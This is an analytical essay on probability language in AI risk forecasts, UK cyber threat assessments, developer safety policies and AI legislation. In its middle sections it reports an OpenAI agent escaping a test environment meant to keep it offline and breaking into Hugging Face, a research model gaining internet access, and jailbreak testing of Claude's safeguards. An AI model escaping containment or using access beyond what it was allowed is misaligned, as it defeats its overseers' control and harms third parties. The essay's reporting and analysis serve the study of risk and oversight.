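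The year in the title was the writers' *mode*, the year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the remaining 47% to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Lifland's median was 2031 when the story appeared in April 2025, so he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after the year in which almost everyone dies in the story.

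Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began and 2028 by the time it was published. Lifland told AXRP that changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, so they mostly kept the original ones.

The revisions continued after publication, as Lifland and his colleagues recorded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* *AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
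|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

They complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied they were confident about 2027. Some newspapers also compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) went further, claiming that *AI 2027* asserts superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within a decade. The writers did think the race ending was the more likely one, but they were far from certain of it.

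*AI 2027* contributed to the confusion by putting a year in its title with no odds beside it. Its foreword did not explain that 2027 had been the mode, or single most likely year, until a note was added in November 2025. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. FutureSearch, which had made its own forecasts for the project, reports the same pattern in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), with forecasts moving later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026.

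In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the story. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group thought its early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but marked itself down for "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges its AI projects, because that had apparently not happened. The dates and details that invited so much misreading also make the story possible to check, unlike a claim such as "AI could transform the world".

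The same update changed what the forecasts mean. The group had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that they didn't. From then on, every date was conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. The writers consider this more informative than guessing at possible slowdowns. But mid-2028 is now the date for a world in which nobody slows AI down, so a minister who wants to know what will happen has to estimate separately how likely that is. Journalists who confused a mode with a median may now leave out this condition as well.

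### Five steps at 50%

A disaster like the one in *AI 2027* requires several steps. Suppose there are five: developers build a sufficiently capable AI, its goals conflict with theirs, someone gives it access to important systems, the people overseeing it miss the warning signs, and nobody can regain control afterwards. If each step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

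Sceptics can fairly use this calculation to warn that a detailed story may be plausible at every step and very improbable as a whole. Five steps is a realistic number, since Koçak and colleagues found that the arguments on the podcast typically had four to seven premises, with a median of five. But the result depends heavily on the inputs, and five steps at 90% each give an overall probability of 59%.

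The multiplication is right only if each figure is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. Steps with a common cause tend to happen together. Imagine a 50% chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all five is

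0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295,

or about 30%, nearly ten times the earlier answer. The first step has a 50% chance, but once it has happened, AI is probably the kind that is hard to control. The chances of the remaining steps therefore rise to 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. Someone who multiplies five separate guesses of 50% has assumed that each step reveals nothing about the next.

There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If each route has an independent 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9% with three routes and about 26% with ten. These figures illustrate the Existential Risk Observatory's complaint that RAND examined only three routes when the Observatory thinks there are many more. But routes often share a step. If they all need an AI with hostile goals, and the chance of that is 5%, adding routes cannot raise the total above 5%.

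*AI 2027* has practically no chance of coming true in every detail, but that is a weak objection to its main message. Any detailed story is just as unlikely to come true exactly, including one in which nothing much happens. The chance of superintelligence this decade is the combined probability of all the stories in which it arrives, so it can be much higher than the chance of any one of them.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises has a similar limit. If the argument is valid, the product is the lowest probability its conclusion can have. LeCun gives three parallel arguments that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy argues through a single nested chain that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. His chain looks more fragile, but some of its steps are close to certain, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.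 If a step is false, his conclusion loses that support but may still be true for other reasons.

### Speculation or planning

El Louadi mainly objects that stories like *AI 2027* present speculation as established risk and so draw attention away from harms that people can already observe. He argued in November 2025 that nobody had seen AI improve itself in a sustained way, and called the existential threat a speculative hypothesis "rather than a demonstrated probability". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also puts present harms first, though it accepts that extreme risks may be real.

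El Louadi is right that neither plausibility nor vividness is evidence. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which is a reason to write scenarios and a reason for readers to be wary of them. But El Louadi doesn't apply this standard consistently. His list of observable harms includes more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a claim about what might happen to those jobs.

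The evidence on self-improvement has also changed since El Louadi wrote. According to the mid-2026 update from Kokotajlo's group, Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI sped up their coding by 1.25 times, and seven months later by 4 times. The group thinks employees probably overestimate the speed-up, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2 times. People still direct the work, so this isn't the runaway process El Louadi has in mind, but his "never observed" objection is weaker than it was.

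Defenders of scenarios say planners need them regardless of how likely they are. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and say writing the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. For example, they tried to write a good ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

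This defence works for exercises, emergency plans and other measures that cost little if the feared future never comes, such as wage insurance. An official can rehearse a response to the theft of a company's most advanced model without believing that the theft will happen in 2027. The defence is weaker for expensive or irreversible measures, such as halting the development of AI. It also only partly fits *AI 2027*, which was published as a best guess about the near future, as military war games usually are not.

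## What is gained when an AI threat assessment uses a fixed scale?

Some official warnings about AI include probabilities. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. In both, it said it would use the government's *probability yardstick*, a published table that matches words to percentage ranges, for every judgement. Readers can look up what the NCSC meant by "likely" and, once the forecast period has ended, try to work out whether it was right.

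### Seven bands with gaps between them

Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence, developed a probability yardstick in the early 2000s. British analysts now share the version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for the profession.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
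| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Unlike the American scale in Directive 203, the British yardstick has gaps, so an analyst who puts a chance at 22% or 37% has to round it to a neighbouring band. Defence Intelligence (2023) explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The rounding matters little, because no gap is wider than five points. The difference between the two countries' vocabularies matters more, since a 43% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one.

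Readers most need the table for the phrase "realistic possibility". Kent would have banned it along with "serious possibility", and in Kucharski's quiz the public disagreed about it more than about any other phrase. PHIA chose terms to match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but that doesn't help readers whose understanding is far from average. The NCSC seems to have seen the problem, since both its assessments introduce the yardstick with the question "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?"

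PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too exact. It also wants to stop analysts from hinting at a judgement without making one, and gives the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

### Eight judgements

The table lists eight of the NCSC's judgements. The percentages come from the yardstick.

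| Published | What the NCSC judged | Phrase and range | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly, 95–100% | January 2026 | No breakthrough in transformative AI |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve "more advanced uses" of AI | Unlikely, 25–35% | Before 2025 | No breakthrough in transformative AI |
| January 2024 | Easier access for novice criminals will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely, 55–75% | January 2026 | No breakthrough in transformative AI |
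| January 2024 | Some states have enough malware to train an AI to write malware that evades detection | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Already | None needed |
| May 2025 | AI will make intrusions more effective, so that attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly, 95–100% | 2027 | None |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use AI automation to evade detection and work at larger scale | Highly likely, 80–90% | 2027 | None |
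| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks | Unlikely, 25–35% | 2027 | None |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | 2027 | Defences lag or don't change |

An expert who thinks fully automated attacks have a 70% chance of arriving by 2027 can dispute the NCSC's range, but would have had no grounds to dispute a statement that such attacks "could" arrive by then.

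The ranges also help with decisions. Suppose a hospital can spend £200,000 on defences that would halve the damage from an attack costing £2 million. By the formula for the payment-system safeguard, the defences are worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 200,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 20%. If the NCSC called such an attack on that hospital "unlikely", the hospital should buy them, because "unlikely" means 25–35% and that whole range is above the threshold. A manager without the yardstick might take "unlikely" as a reason not to buy them.

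The NCSC's May 2025 forecasts used both "by 2027" and "to 2027", which could mean the first day of that year or the last. In early December 2026, they had either less than four weeks or more than a year left to run, depending on the reading.

### Did attacks become more frequent?

The NCSC was most confident that AI would bring more attacks, but its published counts can't show whether it did. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks from September 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting network in the first five months of 2026. That is 40 a month, while the 337 average 28 a month, so the two figures probably count different things. Neither figure shows how many of the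 attackers used AI, or how many attacks there would have been without it.

The better evidence came in November 2026. At the start of the month, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining cheap open models with automated hacking tools that developers had built to test defences. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

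That is good evidence for the May 2025 forecast. It is much less informative about the January 2024 one, whose two-year period had ended about seven months before the rise began. The NCSC had long since treated the earlier forecast as confirmed. In *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*, a press release that followed the assessment, it wrote in the present tense that criminals use AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC may well have been right, but it was judging its own forecast.

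In May 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new kinds of attack. The November update also fits this more specific judgement. It reported that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

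The judgement about fully automated attacks had a harder test in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company described the intrusion as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

The agents were OpenAI's. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how an agent escaped from an environment meant to keep it off the internet and then attacked Hugging Face.

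Whether this was a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" cyber attack depends on what the words mean. "Fully automated" and "end-to-end" seem to fit, since Hugging Face used nearly the same terms. It is less clear that this was an "attack", because Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the NCSC's assessment is about hostile states and criminals. But the judgement was about whether such attacks would be *developed*, and an agent that breaks into a company by accident shows that the capability exists.

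"Advanced" is the hardest word to apply. The NCSC's glossary explains "vulnerability" and "frontier AI" but not "advanced". If the word means beyond the reach of an ordinary criminal, escaping from a test environment and then breaking into a well-known technology company probably qualifies. If it requires stealth, the break-in may not qualify, because Hugging Face detected and contained it. The attacks with tools such as Artex are less likely to qualify, because those tools are easy to detect and, according to the NCSC, offer the typical attacker nothing new.

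On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test from the government's AI Security Institute, which had planted no flaw in it for them to find. The result is evidence about development, though the test was not an attack.

If the NCSC's sentence is read plainly, the event it called unlikely has probably happened, though a scorer who counts only events involving a hostile attacker could reasonably say it hasn't.

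### Marking the forecasts

A Brier score needs a single probability, so the table uses a figure near the middle of each band.

| Judgement | Chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent and intense attacks (May 2025) | 97% | Happened | (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks (May 2025) | 30% | Happened, if Hugging Face counts | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks (May 2025) | 30% | Did not happen, if nothing counts by the deadline | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |
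| "More advanced uses" of AI before 2025 (January 2024) | 30% | Apparently did not happen | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The last outcome is inferred from the NCSC's later assessment, which still placed the full use of AI in advanced operations in the future.

The width of the band has little effect on the score here. A miss would score 0.56 if the NCSC had meant 25% and 0.42 if it had meant 35%. The score changes more, from 0.09 to 0.49, depending on what "advanced" means. Defining that word would have helped more in this case than narrowing the range, although critics of verbal scales tend to complain about vague ranges.

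Even if the break-in counts, it doesn't show that "unlikely" was wrong. The two assessments use "unlikely" in only two judgements. If both events had a 30% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening was 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so one miss out of two is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect.

The miss is still some evidence against the NCSC. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the NCSC is badly overcautious, so that events it calls unlikely happen 60% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is well calibrated. The miss is twice as probable if the NCSC is overcautious, so the sceptic's odds that it is overcautious should rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of about 33%. A strong case would take several more misses.

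The NCSC made one claim without using the yardstick. Directly after calling full automation "unlikely", which means a 25–35% chance, it wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no probability attached. Taken literally, that rules out full automation, so anyone who planned around it had less warning than "unlikely" gave. The NCSC also wrote in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely", and readers who took that seriously would have been less confident in all its forecasts.

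PHIA lets British analysts, like their American counterparts, rate their confidence separately from the likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The NCSC gave no such ratings in either assessment, so a reader can't tell whether "unlikely" was based on good evidence or on a guess about a fast-moving technology.

### Safe bets

The key judgements at the front of the May 2025 assessment use seven probability phrases, five of which are "almost certainly". Some of those five judgements could hardly have turned out wrong. One is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, since security that gives attackers no opportunity wouldn't be insufficient. Another is that keeping pace with the most capable AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience.

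PHIA (2025) tells analysts in its common standards that judgements should be falsifiable and not "tautological or truistic". Truisms also distort the scores. Five safe judgements at 97%, plus the miss on automated attacks, would give an average score of (5 × 0.0009 + 0.49) / 6 = 0.08. That looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but it is almost no guide to the NCSC's skill at difficult forecasts. The judgement on automated attacks, which was much more informative, isn't among the key judgements and comes several pages later.

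The NCSC has good reason to repeat obvious advice to company directors. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, so many directors have evidently not acted on the basics. But this isn't a reason to attach a probability to a claim like "insecure systems are easier to attack", which is clear without a yardstick.

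Other claims in the assessments assign a probability to a loosely defined outcome. In January 2024 the NCSC thought it a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money "may become less important over time" for attackers. The claim is hedged twice, with "realistic possibility" and "may", and has no date. The NCSC's 2026 annual review has a similar problem. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", and a scorer would have to decide what counts as a fundamental change.

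The NCSC also used a second scale in January 2024 to rate how much AI would help different attackers. It runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". A reader without the key would be unlikely to guess that "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". The first scale shows how likely an effect is, but the key to the second gives no quantities, so readers have to judge the size of the effect themselves.

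### Conditions nobody scores

The judgement about critical systems applies only if there is "a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". Mitigations have changed. According to Martin's report of 3 November, the government had used advanced AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in its own networks, and the developers of the Linux operating system's core had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Many organisations probably do lag, since the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained that they keep obsolete systems running to save money. But some organisations always lag, and the NCSC didn't state how many would have to for the judgement to apply.

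If the condition fails, the forecast can't be scored. If it holds, a scorer still needs a way to measure whether critical systems have become more vulnerable, which a count of attacks doesn't provide. Even then, the score would provide little information, because a forecast of 45% gets 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't.

Because the estimate is conditional, it also doesn't give the probability that a minister needs. If the minister thinks there is an 80% chance that defences will lag, the chance of both a lag and more vulnerable systems is 0.8 × 0.45 = 36%, which falls in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". The total chance is higher if systems might become more vulnerable even without a lag. The NCSC gave no probability for the lag, so each reader has to supply one.

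The NCSC attached an even broader condition to its January 2024 forecasts, assuming "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. To its credit, it explained that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for finding unknown flaws. But it defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a "transformative impact on society", so reasonable people could disagree about whether the assumption held. If it didn't, the forecasts that depended on it no longer apply, including those that turned out to be correct.

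### How the percentages disappeared

In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely", an 80–90% chance on the yardstick, that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. Constantin kept the phrase in the article, but the page's title has "likely", which means 55–75%. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) has "will" in the headline and "will likely" in the first line. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, also uses "likely" in the text under a headline that expresses certainty. In Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the country "could be hit", which doesn't specify a probability.

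AsiaOne also changed the event. Its first line covers any AI cyber attack on critical infrastructure, and ransomware with AI-powered malware is only one kind. The broader event must be at least as probable as the narrower one, so "likely" understates the NCSC's view by more than the gap between the bands.

Like journalists, the NCSC dropped the scale in its own announcements. It headlined one *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*. In January 2024, its analysts wrote that easier access would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, but its press release that day used "will contribute". In May 2025, its press office changed "almost certainly" to "are set to".

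Because the original judgements had ranges, readers can measure how far each retelling differed from them, which nobody could do for the forecasts about jobs. Changing "almost certainly" to "will" adds at most five percentage points, so Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the May 2025 assessment, exaggerated very little when he said that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. Electronic Specifier's headline *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* is fair for the same reason. Changing "likely" to "will", as the NCSC's press office did in 2024, adds 25 to 45 points. Tech Monitor, which quoted McFadden, reported that AI tools would "likely" help attackers to exploit known vulnerabilities. The NCSC had written "almost certainly", so the article understated the probability by at least 20 points.

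ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* repeated the NCSC's "almost certainly" and "highly likely" word for word but left out the percentages that define them. Its readers had to guess the odds, just as readers of the Yugoslav estimate did in 1951.

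## When do companies and laws act on a possibility alone?

The NCSC attached odds to its warnings, but developers who test their own models for dangerous abilities often give none when they decide what to release. Bengio and colleagues record in the International AI Safety Report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that any of them would.

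### What Anthropic couldn't exclude

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such decision, made for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matches a model's safeguards to its abilities. The policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A basic background means something like an undergraduate science degree.

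A direct test would have novices build a weapon, which nobody can allow, so Anthropic relied on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work, such as acquiring a virus. It also had experts probe Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks and behaved more worryingly in the expert sessions. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before.

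None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3, but "could not rule out the need" for it. Anthropic turned on the safeguards and continued testing. After Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect its next most advanced model early, partly to be ready before the rules required it and partly to learn from running the safeguards. It also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold, so waiting for an answer could have meant a long delay.

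The main safeguard was a set of extra language models, called classifiers, that read what users send and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. It kept the option of returning to the ordinary safeguards if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

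A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, relayed a *TIME* article as reporting that evaluators "found it may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons". This wording keeps the "may", but "found" changes the account of the decision slightly, because it makes a failure to rule out that ability sound like a discovery.

### Ruling in and ruling out

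Ruling a danger in means showing that a model poses it, and ruling it out means showing that the model doesn't. For many models, nobody has shown either, and a policy has to settle how to treat them. If the policy requires safeguards only once someone has ruled the danger in, developers can release these models without safeguards, and the burden of proof is on whoever fears the danger. If it requires safeguards unless the developer has ruled the danger out, the burden is on the developer.

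Proxy tests are much better at ruling out that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon than at showing that it could. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted said that making these weapons often involves bottleneck steps. A model that can't help with an unavoidable step can't get a novice through the whole process, but a model that can help with that step may still be useless for the others.

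Suppose developers test 1,000 models, 100 of which can help a novice make a weapon. The proxy test flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 360 of the 900 harmless models, because many models are good at one step. Suppose also that slower, conclusive studies identify half of the dangerous models before release and never flag a harmless one.

| Rule | Models with safeguards | Harmless models among them | Dangerous models without safeguards |
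|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards unless testing rules the danger out | 455 | 360 | 5 |
| Add safeguards only when a study rules the danger in | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The first rule protects against 45 additional dangerous models in exchange for 360 needless sets of safeguards, or eight per additional dangerous model. This tradeoff is good if the safeguards are classifiers but terrible if they mean cancelling the release.

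The example also gives some idea of the odds behind "we could not rule it out". A flagged model has a 95 in 455 chance of being dangerous, about 21%, compared with 10% before the test. The flag is evidence of danger, but the model is still probably harmless, and a reader who takes the phrase to mean an even chance will greatly overestimate the risk. A model that the test doesn't flag has a 5 in 545 chance of being dangerous, or just under 1%, so "ruled out" here means very unlikely, not impossible.

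Each rule also rewards a different kind of bad behaviour. When someone has to prove the danger, a developer benefits from not looking for it. When the developer has to prove safety, it benefits from testing, but also from testing badly, because a model given too little time or too few tools can get a low score that lets the company skip the safeguards.

### From "might reach" to "meets"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models that "reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For models that reach the next threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Read literally, these rules don't cover a model that only might have reached a threshold.

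OpenAI has been more cautious than that in practice. In December 2025, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models can pose a "high" risk and was planning layers of safeguards to match. The following September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* covered Astra, a model the company had earlier judged might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

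Unlike the earlier "might", which would survive such failures, the judgement that Astra meets the threshold would be wrong if the model, given the tools, kept failing to break into well-protected systems. It is probably easier to confirm that a model can hack than that it can help someone make biological weapons, because testers can let a model attack a real system that they own, but no laboratory can let a novice finish a pathogen. That may be part of why Anthropic could say only that it "could not rule out" such help.

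### Safety cases

A developer can also write a safety case, an engineering term for a document that sets out the whole argument for ruling out a danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, described safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company wanted structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models show new complexity at each level of capability and are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

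The post appeared while OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and lasted until 1 October. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

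The measures in the November post can illustrate how such an argument works for the claim that a model in training can't do anything outside its test environment. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the containment, which is evidence for the claim as long as they fail to get out. If they do get out, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A critic can attack any of these points, for example by asking how much a model can do in 35 seconds.

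Anthropic could no longer make the simplest safety argument for Claude Opus 4, that the model lacked dangerous abilities, so it argued instead that its safeguards would stop people who tried to misuse the model. To support this, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its restrictions. They and other testers found a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. It also admitted that the first version of its safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect". An argument like this can show that a disaster is unlikely but can't rule it out, and OpenAI's description of a safety case doesn't require the writer to state how unlikely it is.

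Both companies make the argument and also judge it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, though a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic can change its thresholds. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision in May 2025, the month Anthropic launched Opus 4, and five more between February and July 2026.

### How much likelihood the law demands

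Companies can't rewrite a statute like that, so its wording matters more. The table runs roughly from the least demanding wording to the most.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | The OECD's definition of an AI hazard | Governments can record and study the event |
| "reasonably foreseeable" | The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk |
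| "foreseeable and material risk" | California's definition of catastrophic risk | Large developers must publish how they assess and manage the risk |
| Foreseeable and imminent (as reported) | The bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 | The US government may ask a court to block a model |

The first wording comes from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or a breach of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's summary of the definitions, says they should help governments track events in the same way and prevent repeats. "Could plausibly" is loose, but recording an event that was unlikely to cause harm does little damage. A definition that excluded unlikely harms would miss the early warnings that the OECD wants to collect.

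EU legislators define the systemic risk of general-purpose models partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on things like public health and safety. An effect is foreseeable if a careful developer should anticipate it, even if it is unlikely. A fire is foreseeable in any house, for example, though few houses burn in a given year. The word "reasonably" excludes effects that nobody could sensibly have anticipated, but an effect with a 1% chance can easily qualify.

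*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Since those figures already set the size of the harm, "material" presumably refers to its probability and excludes risks too remote to matter. But the law gives no minimum probability, so a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is material.

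Some duties in SB 53 apply at lower odds. Large developers must set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so they have to check for risks that are only possible. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". California also bans developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. If a company wrote that its model "could" be dangerous when its own tests showed this was nearly certain, the statement would be true, but a court would have to decide whether it was misleading.

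Both companies have borrowed these definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" risk to cover both the European and Californian concepts, although their standards differ. Anthropic (2026) recommended California's "foreseeable and material risk" in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposals' test for blocking a deployment is a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

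By October the test was stricter. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent, according to Politico's account as relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* and by Bloomberg (2026) in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*. The bill's damage thresholds match California's.

"Imminent" refers to when something will happen, though readers may take it to mean how likely it is. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening tomorrow is imminent in one sense, while a near-certain catastrophe three years away is not. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That definition puts the risk in the present, but the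 catastrophe itself may come later. A model that can already help someone make a weapon arguably poses a present risk even if the attack is a year away. If a judge read "imminent" as describing the attack, the government would have to wait until the attack was near before it could act.

The FRONTIER Act is also unusual in naming probability. Under its standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account "the probability and magnitude" of both. This is close to the reasoning behind the action threshold, where a bigger loss justifies acting at a lower probability. A fixed phrase such as "foreseeable and material" doesn't adjust for the size of the loss, so the same words apply to a risk of killing 51 people and a risk of killing five million. The drawback of the Act's standard is that someone has to estimate the probability,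 which is difficult.

### Who has to persuade the court

Under the October draft, the government would bear the burden of proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

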